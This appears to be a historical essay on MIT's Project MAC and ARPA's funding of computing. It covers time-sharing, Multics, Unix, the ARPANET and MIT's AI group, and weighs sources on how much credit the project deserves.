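# Project MAC's legacy as a model for government funding of AI and computing research

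## What Project MAC was

Project MAC was a computing research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It began on July 1, 1963, and kept that name until 1975. Most of its money came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The US government set up ARPA in 1958, soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to pay for military research beyond the immediate needs of the armed services. Some Project MAC researchers built computer systems that many people could use at once, and others studied artificial intelligence (AI). The project also gave researchers elsewhere in MIT money and computer access for their own work.

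People who want governments to fund research generously and supervise it loosely often cite Project MAC as proof that the approach works. How well the example supports their case depends a good deal on what was already under way at MIT, because ARPA built on existing work there. A small group had demonstrated a working time-sharing system, the technology most closely associated with the project, more than a year and a half before the project began.

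### Batch processing and time-sharing

MIT's Computation Center opened in 1957 with one large IBM computer, which IBM owned and lent for free on the condition that MIT share it. MIT got one eight-hour shift a day, some forty other New England colleges got another, and IBM kept the third. *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011) reports that IBM used the computer partly to calculate yacht handicaps, because the company's president raced big yachts. When a request came in, the operators had to stop whatever was running to do the calculation.

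With machine time this scarce, the center used batch processing. Operators queued programs and ran them in groups, so that the computer never sat idle while somebody thought. Robert Fano, the MIT electrical engineer who became Project MAC's first director, described the routine in his 1985 lecture *The Birth of Time-Shared Computing*. A programmer punched a program onto cards and handed them over a counter. An operator copied the cards onto magnetic tape, ran the tape on the computer and printed the output. This often took one or two days, so a programmer could lose two days to a misplaced comma. Programmers therefore asked for everything they could think of on each run, and went home with inches of printout. Fano argued that this wasted a lot of computing too, although the machine looked fully busy.

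People at MIT knew a more pleasant way to work, using the TX-0, an experimental computer on loan from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. By 1961 it stood one floor above the Computation Center. Its users signed up for a slot, sat at the console and fixed mistakes as they appeared. Nobody could afford to run a big IBM machine that way. Fano recalled that the list rent for the center's computer was $17,000 a month for the memory alone, and about as much again for the processing unit.

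John McCarthy, an AI researcher then on the MIT faculty, proposed time-sharing in a memo dated January 1, 1959. He later explained in *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (1983) that he meant an operating system that lets each user behave as though in sole control of a computer. McCarthy had a practical reason to want this, because AI programs needed constant debugging. Jerome Saltzer, a member of Project MAC, told Chiou, Music and colleagues for *A Marriage of Convenience* (2001) that AI programmers needed a dozen exchanges with the machine an hour rather than one a day.

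Time-sharing relies on the difference in speed between people and computers. *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* (Corbató, Daggett and Daley, 1962) describes a supervisor program that runs each user's program in turn for a short burst. If every program gets a turn about once every fifth of a second, roughly a person's reaction time, each user sees a machine that responds to single keystrokes. When *n* people want service at the same moment, each gets on average 1/*n* of the computer's speed. This slowdown hardly matters during debugging, because most of a programmer's requests then need very little computation.

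*The MAC System* (Fano, 1964) reproduces in full one of Fano's sessions at a terminal. On June 9, 1964, he worked from 10:36 to 11:39 a.m., writing a program to find prime numbers. He left out a word, and the computer typed back an error message. He added the word and had a working version about seven minutes after his first attempt. The whole session used only 1.3 minutes of computer time.

Not everyone liked the idea. Fano remembered Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, seriously arguing that it was morally wrong to let someone type an instruction directly into a computer. Gene Amdahl, who designed IBM's 360 computers, thought it was bad to interrupt a running program. Both worried about wasting machine time, which was reasonable given how much it cost. Users may have found the opposite in practice. Peter Denning, a graduate student at the project from 1964,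 wrote in *Project MAC Recollections* (2014) that batch systems cost more per completed job once all the debugging runs were counted, but he gives no figures.

Fernando Corbató, who ran the Computation Center day to day, thought a modest demonstration would help people see the point of time-sharing. In the spring of 1961 he began building one with two of the center's programmers, Marjorie Daggett and Robert Daley, and by November they could show it on the center's IBM 709. They called it the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) because the ordinary batch system could keep running alongside it. This first version was crude. The 709's memory held about 32,000 words of data. The supervisor program took up 5,000 of those, and the rest had room for only one user's program at a time. To switch users, the supervisor copied one program out to magnetic tape and read in the next.

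Histories usually say the demonstration served four users. Walden and Van Vleck mention four typewriter terminals, but Daley told them he remembered a system for three. The paper that Corbató and colleagues gave in May 1962 describes three people at typewriters and a fourth "user", the batch system, which took whatever computer time they left over. This probably explains the difference.

ARPA paid for none of this early work. Much of the money for CTSS research came from National Science Foundation (NSF) grants to the Computation Center, and IBM supplied the machine. Over the next year and a half, the group moved CTSS to a newer IBM computer with twice the memory, a disk for users' files and equipment for connecting terminals over telephone lines. Corbató later suggested that they could build the system piece by piece because they had made no promises to anyone.

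### How the project began

MIT had meanwhile been considering how to address its shortage of computing. In April 1961, a faculty study group recommended that the institute acquire a large time-sharing computer. Its members visited manufacturers and found none interested in offering one. According to Chiou and colleagues, the administration hesitated, partly over the cost and partly because IBM promised to meet MIT's needs at little or no charge if it waited for the 360. McCarthy, who by then chaired the committee working on the plan, lost patience and left for Stanford in 1962.

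J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who had taught at MIT, revived the plan. His 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis" argued for close partnership between people and computers. In 1962 he became the first director of ARPA's new Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which had money to spend on computing research. That November he and Fano attended a meeting on military command and computer networks in Hot Springs, Virginia. According to Van Vleck's *Project MAC* (2026), Licklider suggested on the train back to Washington that Fano start a large project at MIT. He had in mind $2 million for 1963 and $3 million for 1964, if Fano could work out how to spend it.

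Fano wrote the proposal between Thanksgiving and New Year, using the study group's report, and MIT submitted it on January 1, 1963. ARPA authorized the funding on March 1. The Office of Naval Research, which handled the contract for ARPA, initially awarded $2,220,000. MIT's administration also approved the plan quickly, although Fano later learned that the dean of engineering had told his secretary to file it under "FF", for "Fano's Folly".

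Fano gave the project three aims and named no military application in any of them. The first was to gradually develop a computer system "easily and independently accessible to a large number of people", with better terminals, programming aids and shared files. The second was to explore what such a system could do for research and education. The third was to train students and faculty, both at MIT and elsewhere, for a field that had few trained people. He insisted that the aims depended on one another, because one could not design an interactive system without many people using it.

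The name had two meanings from the start. MIT's press office explained in its *Fact Sheet on Project MAC* (1964) that "machine-aided cognition" was the project's objective and "multiple access computers" the main tool for reaching it. Van Vleck, who worked at the project first as a student programmer and then on its staff, recalls that the AI researchers favored the first meaning and the systems builders the second. DARPA, ARPA's successor, gives a third version, "Project on Mathematics and Computation", on its short page *Project MAC*, but this resembles neither of the meanings MIT published in 1964.

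MAC was deliberately called a "project." Fano wanted people from all over MIT, and he told Chiou and colleagues that these people would not have come if joining had meant giving up their own laboratories. They therefore kept their existing posts while taking part in MAC.

Project MAC opened with a six-week summer study for 57 visitors from universities, government and industry, who tried out CTSS on the Computation Center's machine because the project's own had not arrived. Nobody wrote a final report, and Fano later called the study a "get acquainted party". The project's own computer, an IBM 7094 that ARPA paid for, arrived in October 1963 and was running CTSS in November. Within a year the project had 108 typewriter terminals, most of them on campus, but only 24 could be active at once.

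### Money and people

Fano recalled that the contract paid $3 million a year after a smaller first award. *Targeting the Computer*, a 1987 book by the economist Kenneth Flamm that Van Vleck quotes, puts the peak at $4.3 million in 1969, followed by a fall to under $3 million in 1973 and a recovery later in the decade. A history of ARPA's projects by Sidney Reed and two co-authors gives an estimate, from MIT's records, of about $25 million for 1963 to 1970. That averages a little over $3 million a year, roughly in line with the other figures. Van Vleck warns that the budget numbers come from various sources and may be wrong in places. In later years, the NSF and other agencies contributed alongside ARPA.

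The sources agree less well on staff numbers. Flamm says the research staff peaked at 400 in 1967. Van Vleck, who counted names in the project's annual reports, also gets 400 for 1966–67, but counts 475 for the year before and 440 for 1969–70. His lowest count before the AI group left is 233, for 1968–69, and it is hard to believe that the project lost a third of its people that year and then nearly doubled.

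Much of the difficulty in stating the size of Project MAC's staff is probably in deciding whom to count. Some years' reports included undergraduates and others did not. The July 1965 personnel list included professors, students and programmers, but also machine operators, secretaries, guests from Boeing and the National Security Agency, and outside users at other universities, such as McCarthy at Stanford. For the second half of 1973, Project MAC reported about 275 people, but the groups it itemized, including 27 faculty members and 45 undergraduates, add up to only 225. "Several hundred" is a safe description of the staff in most years, if it is not taken to mean several hundred full-time researchers.

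### Where the money went, and what became of the project

Van Vleck divides the project's resources roughly into thirds. One third went to computer systems, first to improve CTSS and then to build its successor, Multics. Another went to the AI group, which McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had started in 1959 and Minsky led after McCarthy left. The AI group had its own computers. Fano said it also had its own ARPA contract, and he suspected that somebody did not trust him to give it enough.

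The last third supported other research at MIT. By 1965 people from fourteen departments and four interdepartmental laboratories were taking part. Biologists used the system to build models of protein and DNA molecules, civil engineers to design bridges, physicists to study plasmas, and the management school to simulate an automated stock exchange. Other sponsors provided the main funding for some of this work, and Project MAC acknowledged them in its reports. MAC's progress reports therefore include results that ARPA's grant did not fully fund.

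The split into thirds is only approximate. Van Vleck cites a National Academy of Sciences report that put ARPA's spending on Multics at $2 million a year for eight years, or $16 million. The total for 1963 to 1970 was about $25 million, so Multics alone would have taken well over a third unless much of its spending came after 1970. Big computers were expensive, so a third of the research effort need not have meant a third of the spending.

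In 1970 the AI group left to form MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Chiou and colleagues found no single cause for the split. The two groups had different aims and habits and had come to depend on separate computers, and there were complaints about space and funding. The remaining group continued as Project MAC until 1975, when it became the Laboratory for Computer Science. In 2003 the two laboratories merged to form the MIT Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL).

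## How ARPA chose and supervised the work

The NSF used peer review, asking outside experts in the field to judge each grant application. According to the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, *Funding a Revolution* (1999), IPTO instead relied on internal reviews and on the judgment of its program managers, who chose projects and followed their progress. Most of these managers were academics on two-year appointments who had done research in the fields they funded.

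### From a suggestion to a contract

Jack Ruina, who became ARPA's director in 1961, was the first scientist in the job. He hired Licklider, left most decisions to office directors and program managers, and cared more about scientific quality than about immediate military use.

Licklider ran all of IPTO, but for Project MAC he did a program manager's work himself. The project began with his suggestion to Fano, whereas NSF applicants normally brought their own ideas to the agency. The National Research Council reports that Licklider chose MIT because many kinds of computing research were under way there, including Minsky's work on AI and Douglas Ross's on computer-aided design. He had also taught at MIT, a connection outside reviewers might have asked about.

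A project usually needed two approvals above the program manager, one from IPTO's director and one from ARPA's. In *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969*, Russell (2001) quotes an interview in which Al Blue, an IPTO administrator, said that a manager with a good idea "has got two people to convince". The National Research Council prints the same remark but cites an interview with Robert Taylor, who directed IPTO from 1966 to 1969. Because Licklider, IPTO's director, backed Project MAC himself, it presumably needed only the approval of Ruina, ARPA's director.

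Blue also recalled that ARPA could get an idea in the morning and have the researcher at work under a letter of intent by four o'clock the next day. ARPA took two months to approve Project MAC, which is still quick for so large an award. A National Academies tribute to Fano repeats a legend that approval came within a week, which may describe MIT's side of the decision.

ARPA did all this under existing Pentagon rules. It could accept unsolicited proposals, award contracts without competition, and commit money several years ahead. Some of its funds did not expire at the end of the budget year.

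### Large contracts to a few places

Licklider wanted to build up a few "centers of excellence" instead of spreading small grants widely. Fano remembered that people at the top of the Defense Department approved. IPTO's budget was about $12 million in 1963 and $15 million in 1965, and nearly a fifth of it went to Project MAC.

The NSF would have found this hard. It was responsible for science across the country and had to consider geography, which Taylor said ARPA never did. Its peer reviewers handled individual projects well but were unlikely to back a large team. The NSF also had much less money for computing research. In 1967 it put all its support for computing into one office with a budget of $12.8 million, of which $11.3 million went to computing services for universities. The remaining $1.5 million was about half of what Project MAC received in a typical year.

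Taylor could not remember IPTO ever funding one person's work. He thought individuals could find support in many places but teams building whole computer systems could not, partly because universities rewarded individual achievement. Time-sharing needed a team to write the software, adapt the hardware and look after the users. The long contracts also let graduate students count on support until they finished their degrees.

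In practice the agencies complemented one another. NSF grants had helped pay for CTSS before IPTO existed, and the Office of Naval Research often gave small contracts to researchers whom ARPA later funded on a larger scale. ARPA could therefore make some of its large investments in people and ideas that other agencies had already tried out.

### Supervision and meetings

Most Defense Department research contracts came with detailed specifications and close monitoring, and scientists had complained about this for years. J.W. Marchetti, a civilian who had run a laboratory under military control, told a congressional hearing in 1954 that officers mistook a healthy laboratory's activity for chaos and stifled it by imposing order. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, an essay on IPTO's origins, quotes his testimony.

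IPTO hired managers who understood the research and mostly let the researchers work without interference. People at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory already worked this way. An engineer who helped build the SAGE air-defense system there recalled that the team had used money set aside for advanced research to build a large new computer memory without asking their steering committee. Three of IPTO's first four directors, Licklider, Ivan Sutherland and Lawrence Roberts, had worked at Lincoln and may have brought the habit with them. The other, Taylor, came from NASA.

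IPTO held annual meetings at which its contractors presented results and argued about them, and similar meetings just for graduate students. Program managers learned how the work was going, and researchers in related areas got to know one another. The meetings also provided some of the expert criticism that an NSF applicant faced before getting any money, but the critics depended on the same sponsor as the people they were criticizing.

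### Norberg and O'Neill's history

Much of what historians know about IPTO comes from Norberg, O'Neill and Freedman's *Transforming computer technology* (1996). Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill worked at the Charles Babbage Institute, a center for the history of computing at the University of Minnesota, and Kerry Freedman prepared the study of computer graphics. The book covers IPTO from 1962 to 1986, with one chapter on management and one each on time-sharing, graphics, networks and AI.

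Norberg and O'Neill argue that IPTO's management shaped the technical results as much as the researchers' intentions did. Norberg (1997), in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation*, summarizes the practices they credit. The office recruited technically able people and gave them unusual freedom within the agency's mission. It approved projects quickly and could support risky ones for a long time. Its managers thought up projects, organized and monitored them, and helped spread the results. Norberg adds that IPTO took some of these methods from other military agencies.

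He writes that AI research "virtually owes its progress" to IPTO, but that in time-sharing the office's researchers joined work already under way and sped it up. His account of time-sharing fits the history of CTSS well.

The book grew out of a study that the Defense Department paid for. The Charles Babbage Institute (1991) reported in its newsletter that O'Neill was working on it almost full time and Norberg half time, under a contract with the department. The study produced a 380-page report, Norberg and O'Neill's *A History of the Information Processing Techniques Office* (1992). In the book's first sentence, they disclosed the sponsorship, named the contract, and distinguished the book from the report.

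The historian Roy Rosenzweig (1998), in *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*, thought the sponsor's funding partly explained the book's focus on the organization. He admired its "great care and mastery" but complained that its authors "champion their subjects", are largely uncritical of ARPA's military mission, and never discuss how the armed forces used computers in Vietnam. He did not accuse the Pentagon of influencing their conclusions. Booksellers reprint an extract from *Science* that calls the book "solid and informative".

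Official sponsorship did not always go so smoothly. Roland (2002) writes in *Strategic Computing*, a history of a later DARPA program, that his contract with the agency was "fraught with difficulty" and ended before he had finished the work.

The interviews may be a bigger problem than the contract. Defense Department money made 45 of them possible, and Rosenzweig notes that several other histories use them. Russell relies heavily on the institute's interviews, and the National Research Council cites both interviews and the book, so their agreement with Norberg and O'Neill is not independent confirmation. Nearly everyone Russell quotes from these interviews had handed out ARPA's money or received it, and researchers whom IPTO turned down might have remembered the office less favorably.

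### How free the researchers were

Norberg writes that IPTO's programs had specific objectives and were not meant as general support for computing research. The office chose them to remove bottlenecks in command and control, the military's term for gathering information and directing forces. President Kennedy asked Congress for better command and control systems in March 1961, and ARPA set up IPTO partly in response. Norberg and O'Neill quote Licklider telling a military official that ARPA should fund only research likely to solve problems of interest to the Defense Department.

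The military had a problem that interactive computing might solve. Les Earnest, an engineer who worked on Air Force intelligence systems, described a batch-processing computer at Strategic Air Command whose data were about three days old by the time anyone could query them. Much of the information was useful for only a few hours, so the officers kept using paper and grease pencils. The general in charge then ordered each watch officer to submit at least two queries per shift. When Earnest's team checked the logs several months later, the total number of queries was exactly the required minimum.

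Yet Licklider later said that his program "really wasn't a command and control research program" but an interactive computing program. He saw no conflict, because he believed that good command and control depended on interactive computing. The historian Janet Abbate, whom Rosenzweig cites, is more skeptical and suggests that the military rationale may sometimes have come after the fact.

The National Research Council puts more weight on the researchers' freedom. It says ARPA managed with a "light touch" and warns against crediting the agency's success in computing to management alone. Sutherland similarly said that good research comes "from the researchers themselves".

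Russell points instead to Cold War politics. After Sputnik, scientists and officials widely agreed that national security depended on basic research, and members of Congress were reluctant to stop the Pentagon from doing what it thought best. IPTO also owed some of its freedom to being a small part of a rich agency, where it attracted little attention. It received only 5 to 10 percent of ARPA's budget during the 1960s (under 5 percent in 1963, by Russell's own figures), and Ruina spent most of his time on missile defense and the detection of nuclear tests. Licklider called this treatment "a kind of benign neglect".

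For Project MAC, these accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. Licklider chose interactive computing as the goal, and Fano and his colleagues, whose proposal named no military application, decided how to pursue it. Since Licklider and the researchers wanted the same thing, the project is a weak test of how much freedom ARPA would allow.

ARPA began planning a computer network, the ARPANET, in 1966. Most of the universities it funded did not want to share their computers. Lawrence Roberts, who managed the project at ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), told them that they would take part anyway, and that IPTO would buy them no new machines until they had used up what was available on the network. He recalled that Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy fought him "all along the way", although they later came to like it.

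Paul Edwards, another historian of Cold War computing, goes further and argues that military aims pushed computing in particular directions. Rosenzweig objects that Edwards never explains how computers would look today without defense money. The objection is fair, and without that explanation the claim is hard to test.

### Weak points

IPTO's methods gave a few officials a great deal of power. In 1966 Taylor wanted to hire Roberts, who preferred to stay at Lincoln Laboratory. Taylor learned that the Defense Department supplied 51 percent of the laboratory's funding, and asked ARPA's director to call the head of the laboratory and say that Roberts should take the job. By January 1967 Roberts was working at the Pentagon. Taylor himself called the tactic "blackmail". Hiring Roberts worked out well for the ARPANET, but officials could have used the same pressure just as easily to support a bad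 idea.

A change of director could also change the whole program. George Heilmeier, who came from industry and led the agency from 1975 to 1977, wanted useful applications and more formal management. When Licklider returned to run IPTO in 1974 and 1975, he found it changed, and the agency then struggled to find a successor.

Concentrating the money also left most universities out. By 1979 about 120 US universities had computer science departments, but only fifteen of them had ARPANET connections. ARPA trained many graduate students but did little to help them continue the same research at other universities. The National Research Council sees an indirect and possibly unintended benefit in this, because graduates who could not stay in ARPA's circle took its tools and methods elsewhere, often into civilian work.

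During the Vietnam War, students and faculty on many campuses protested against military research, and some universities changed their policies. At MIT, researchers and students stopped work for a day in March 1969 over the uses of science, and in November demonstrators targeted a campus laboratory that designed missile guidance systems. Project MAC's work was far less obviously military, but the Pentagon also provided most of its money.

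### The Mansfield Amendment

The Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed in 1969 as part of the defense authorization act for 1970, barred military funding for any research without a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function". Blue remembered that IPTO had "no concern with relevance" before the amendment.

The amendment did not last long. Some program managers thought they could satisfy it by rewriting their project descriptions, and the National Research Council thinks they were often right. IPTO had at first classified all its computing research as basic. By the early 1970s, more than half its budget was in the next category, "exploratory development", which also accounted for most of the office's growth after 1971. Some of this shift was probably relabeling.

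IPTO's budget for basic research declined during the 1970s, and the NSF took over much of that work. A program manager from the period recalled "tremendous pressure" to produce things that looked as if they would soon be useful. Robert Kahn, who became IPTO's director in 1979, made restoring the money for basic research one of his main goals.

It is hard to say how much of this the amendment caused. The war was squeezing the Pentagon's research budgets, and the Nixon administration wanted computer scientists to work on specific national problems. After a decade of research, IPTO also wanted to try some of the results on a large scale. In 1972 the ARPANET and ILLIAC IV, an experimental supercomputer, took up a significant part of its budget. The fall in Project MAC's funding after 1969 fits the date of the amendment but could equally reflect the cost of these two projects. Defense Department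 funding for mathematics and computer science reached its low point in 1975, after the amendment had lapsed, so the political mood behind the amendment probably did more lasting harm than the rule itself.

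## What came out of it: interactive computing, Unix, the ARPANET and MIT's AI research

The National Research Council credits Project MAC with many spin-offs, including Unix, the spreadsheet and the first Internet software for personal computers. The project had some part in all of these, but in several cases other people did and funded most of the work.

### Interactive computing

Besides CTSS, two other time-sharing systems were running in Cambridge before Project MAC began. Jack Dennis and his students at MIT built one in 1962 on a PDP-1, a small computer from Digital Equipment Corporation. Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the research firm where Licklider worked before he joined ARPA, finished another that September.

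ARPA's money let MIT try time-sharing with a much larger group of users. Project MAC's machine ran CTSS all the time, whereas the Computation Center's still ran batch jobs for part of the day. About 350 people used the Project MAC machine in 1966–67. According to Van Vleck, users had contributed about half of CTSS's commands by the end of 1966.

Some of what users wanted had little to do with computing power. CTSS at first let people open only their own files. Corbató found that they wanted to share them, so a later version allowed a file's owner to let others read or change it. *Extending Interactivity*, an essay on the spread of time-sharing, describes a mail program that Van Vleck and Noel Morris wrote for CTSS in 1965 and a command for sending messages on a system at the System Development Corporation (SDC) in California. People probably started sending messages wherever they shared a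 computer.

The project also put pressure on manufacturers to adopt time-sharing. MIT needed special hardware for the successor to CTSS, and IBM was unwilling to modify its machines, so MIT chose General Electric in August 1964. The National Research Council says that Project MAC's early results then convinced IBM and its competitors that they had to pursue time-sharing. By 1967 twenty firms were competing for a $20 million market in time-shared computing for businesses. By the mid-1970s almost every new mainframe included time-sharing.

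Customers had a good economic reason to share a mainframe. At the time, a mainframe's power rose roughly as the square of its price, a rule known as Grosch's law. If ten customers pooled what each would have spent on a small machine, they could buy one with a hundred times the power, or ten times as much each.

It is harder to say how much of the new time-sharing industry resulted from Project MAC. The time-sharing market was still tiny in 1967 compared with US sales of computing equipment, which had already reached $1.5 billion in 1960. Two of the time-sharing companies, Tymshare and Comshare, bought dozens of SDS 940 computers, whose software came from Project Genie, a smaller ARPA-funded project at Berkeley. According to the Good Science Project, a science-funding group, BBN built one of the first commercial systems largely with its own resources. The industry is therefore better evidence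 for ARPA's time-sharing program as a whole than for Project MAC alone.

The National Research Council's stronger claim, that Project MAC was "largely responsible" for bringing computers into the home, is hard to accept. The same chapter traces the personal computer to Douglas Engelbart's work at the Stanford Research Institute, which ARPA and NASA funded, and to Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto. Two students who had worked at Project MAC came up with the idea for the spreadsheet, which a private company turned into VisiCalc. The networking software came from Project MAC's laboratory after it had changed its name.

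Wesley Clark, who designed the TX-0, opposed time-sharing at MIT. He argued that researchers needed small machines of their own, with good displays and immediate responses, and he came closer to predicting the home computer than time-sharing's supporters did. His colleagues thought such machines would cost too much, and in 1961 they were probably right.

### Unix

In the mid-1960s CTSS could serve only about thirty people at once and could not run continuously. Corbató wanted a "computer utility" that hundreds of people could use at any hour, much as they used electricity. Project MAC set out to build one, called Multics (Multiplexed Information and Computing Service), with Bell Telephone Laboratories and GE, which supplied the computer.

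Multics was ambitious in several ways. Its virtual memory moved data between main memory and disk automatically, so a program could use far more memory than the machine's main memory could hold. Users could put directories inside other directories, and each file had a list of the people allowed to use it. Operators could add or remove processors and disks while the system was running. The designers wrote the system in a high-level language, PL/I, when most operating systems were written in assembly language, in which programmers specify the machine's individual instructions.

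PL/I was harder to use than anyone had expected. A contractor spent a year trying to write a compiler, the program that translates PL/I into machine instructions, and failed, so two Multics programmers wrote a simpler substitute. Chiou and colleagues report that early versions of Multics took more than an hour to start, and printing the contents of memory after a crash took another hour or two. Developing Multics took about twice as long and cost about twice as much as planned.

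In 1968 ARPA sent a committee to review Multics. People expected the committee to recommend cancellation, but it told ARPA to continue, and ARPA's patience produced a working system. Bell Labs withdrew in April 1969, six months before Multics opened as a regular service at MIT. According to *Extending Interactivity*, the designers had hoped for 200 or more simultaneous users and at first got about 60. The National Research Council says the system eventually handled 300. Honeywell, which took over from GE, sold it commercially from 1973. More than 80 sites installed Multics, and the last customers used it until 2000.

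Dennis Ritchie and Ken Thompson were among the last people at Bell Labs still working on Multics. Ritchie (1980), in *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System*, recalled that Multics could not yet support many users but could support their small group, "albeit at exorbitant cost". They had come to enjoy working on a shared system, especially the contact with other users. During 1969 they repeatedly asked for a computer on which to write a new operating system, but their managers had just withdrawn from an expensive operating system project and never agreed.

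Thompson had meanwhile written a game, Space Travel, in which the player flew a ship around the solar system. A single game cost about $75 in computer time on the laboratory's big machine, so he and Ritchie rewrote it for a little-used PDP-7. Thompson then used the PDP-7 to try out a file system they had designed on blackboards with a colleague, and added the other parts of an operating system. Another colleague, Brian Kernighan, suggested the name Unix in 1970 as a pun on Multics. That year the group finally got about $65,000 from Bell Labs for a newer computer by promising a system for editing and formatting text. The laboratory's patent department was soon using the system to type patent applications.

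Ritchie and Thompson kept a good deal from Multics. Ritchie (1977), in *The UNIX Time-sharing System*, says Multics suggested the Unix view of a file as a plain sequence of bytes. Multics also let users send a program's output to a file instead of the terminal, but they had to type one clumsy command before running the program and another afterward. In Unix they typed a ">" and the file's name. Ritchie thought nobody had made this improvement to Multics because Bell Labs wrote the input and output software and MIT wrote the command interpreter. Thompson controlled both parts of Unix and needed only an hour or so to make the change.

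Unix's developers rejected Multics's size and much of its machinery. The first version of Unix for the new computer, which had 24 kilobytes of memory, held only one user's program in memory at a time. Some ideas came from elsewhere. Thompson knew Berkeley's time-sharing system, which started new programs in a way similar to Unix. Doug McIlroy of Bell Labs pushed for "pipes", which feed the output of one program straight into another, and Ritchie doubted that these owed much to Multics.

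ARPA's share of the credit for Unix is hard to determine. Bell Labs paid the programmers and bought the machine. Dennis Ritchie also wrote that Unix was arguably "a modern implementation of MIT's CTSS", and CTSS was working before ARPA funded anything at MIT. But the Bell Labs group had used CTSS while developing Multics, and ARPA paid for much of both systems during those years. In *Interview with Dennis Ritchie*, part of an oral history of Unix, Ritchie says he had encountered interactive computing at MIT before joining Bell Labs.

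ARPA's support was therefore probably one of the causes of Unix, although neither ARPA nor Bell Labs planned it. Brown argues in *Unix*, the introduction to the same oral history, that the company's loss of interest in computing gave its researchers room for independent work. Ritchie's story of rejected proposals suggests that this freedom came with limited funding.

### The ARPANET

Project MAC's 1963 summer study, which Licklider had suggested, brought together many of the people who would later use a national network. No complete list of the 57 visitors seems to exist, but Van Vleck found some names in the project's first progress report, including Engelbart, the British computer designer Maurice Wilkes and Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play checkers. Several participants stayed on at the project.

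The visitors also used SDC's time-sharing computer in Santa Monica, California, through teletype terminals at MIT, six years before the ARPANET. But each connection reached only one system, and the two computers could not exchange data directly.

By 1966 Taylor had three terminals at ARPA for three different time-sharing systems, one of them at MIT, and thought that a single terminal should reach them all. Roberts had already decided that networking was the most important problem in computing, after talking with Licklider, Corbató and the computer scientist Alan Perlis at a conference in 1964. ARPA's director moved $1 million from missile defense to start work on a network.

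Saving money was part of the case for the ARPANET. ARPA's research sites kept asking for large computers, and Living Internet, a history website, reports that Roberts's plan promised savings if researchers could run programs on one another's machines. The sites' common sponsor also made the experiment easier. Roberts and Wessler explained in *The ARPA Network* (1971) that by starting with ARPA-funded projects, they could put off deciding how sites would charge one another for computer time. This is an example of ARPA's way of supporting its contractors, which Hauben calls crucial to the network's success in *Behind the Net*.

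The ARPANET's main technical idea, packet switching, came from outside Project MAC. A computer divides a message into small blocks, each carrying its destination, and the network passes them along whatever route is available. Paul Baran developed the idea at the RAND Corporation in the early 1960s while studying communications that could survive a nuclear attack, and Donald Davies did so independently at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1965. DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020) mistakenly describes packet switching, which predates the network, as a response to problems that appeared as the network grew.

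Wesley Clark, who had opposed time-sharing at MIT, suggested giving each ARPANET site a separate small computer to handle network traffic. In 1968, BBN won the contract to build these machines. Frank Heart led its team after fifteen years at Lincoln Laboratory, according to *A Culture of Innovation* (Walden and Nickerson, 2011). The Good Science Project argues that a firm was better suited than a university laboratory to such a long engineering job. None of the first four sites was at MIT, and the first signal passed between UCLA and the Stanford Research Institute on October 29, 1969.

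Project MAC, which Licklider was directing by then, set up a computer networks group that year. Members of the Multics team also played a substantial part in designing and implementing the ARPANET from 1969 on. So Project MAC helped create demand for a network and later supplied some of the engineers, but IPTO and BBN deserve most of the credit for building it.

### MIT's AI research

The AI group was four years old when it joined Project MAC. Joel Moses, one of Minsky's graduate students, told Chiou and colleagues that the group started when Minsky and McCarthy met the director of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics in a hallway and asked him for money. He asked how much they needed, they said $50,000, and he agreed.

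Chiou and colleagues write that Project MAC increased the AI group's funding by two orders of magnitude. This must be too high, because a hundred times the original $50,000 is $5 million, more than the whole project received even in its best year. ARPA normally let a project's director divide the money, but here it guaranteed the AI group a third. A third of the project's usual $3 million would be about $1 million, or twenty times the group's original funding.

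Minsky ran the group with Seymour Papert, who arrived soon after McCarthy left. The graduate students worked mostly on robot vision and movement, on language, and on ways to represent knowledge as symbols. The "hackers", a word that then meant people who loved programming and taking machines apart, were upstairs with the computers. Many were undergraduates from MIT's model railroad club, where they had worked on the switching system under the tracks.

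Minsky recruited people by leaving the door open. Gerald Sussman, then a student, wandered in and wrote a program that learned tic-tac-toe using a neural network, a set of simple connected units whose connections change with experience. Minsky asked why he had made the connections random, and Sussman said he did not want the program to have any preconceptions. Minsky replied that it still had them, but Sussman didn't know what they were, and offered him a job. While still a freshman, Sussman sat on the committee that chose a supplier for a $400,000 computer memory.

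The hackers worked with little supervision. They decided for themselves what the computers needed, picked locks to get at equipment, and broke into CTSS to print its users' passwords, which they slid under an administrator's door. Richard Greenblatt wrote a chess program that beat some human opponents, but he spent so much time at the laboratory that he failed out of MIT. Minsky protected the hackers from the rest of Project MAC, once telling an administrator that the beer cans he had found in the trash were microwave antennas.

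They also wrote down very little. Chiou and colleagues found only one thesis, from 1976, on the group's work on computer systems, so they relied on interviews and Steven Levy's book *Hackers*. Van Vleck thinks the book may be right about the AI group, but says its description of the rest of the project differs a good deal from what he remembers.

By 1967 Multics was clearly going to be late, and the group needed a system that could control cameras and robot arms. Minsky wanted several users to share the group's PDP-6 computer, but the hackers hated time-sharing, which they associated with slow responses and other people's rules. Ed Fredkin, who had worked on BBN's system, spent months persuading Greenblatt. Another hacker, Stewart Nelson, supposedly threatened to destroy the computer, and gave in only when Fredkin promised that one person could still use it alone late at night.

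Greenblatt and Nelson then wrote the core of the new system in a few weeks. Tom Knight named it the Incompatible Timesharing System (ITS), as a joke on CTSS. It gave a small number of people fast responses and let each run several programs at once. It had no passwords, and anyone could read or change anyone else's files. The hackers reasoned that nobody would bother to crash a system if crashing it was easy, and this seems to have worked within their small group.

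ITS also handled interruptions neatly. When one program needed to examine another that was in the middle of a request to the operating system, ITS either finished the request or backed it up to a point from which it could restart. No program ever encountered another's request half done, which made debugging much easier. Knight recalled that ITS ran for six to eight months at a time on unreliable hardware. Corbató was less impressed and called it "a clubhouse system".

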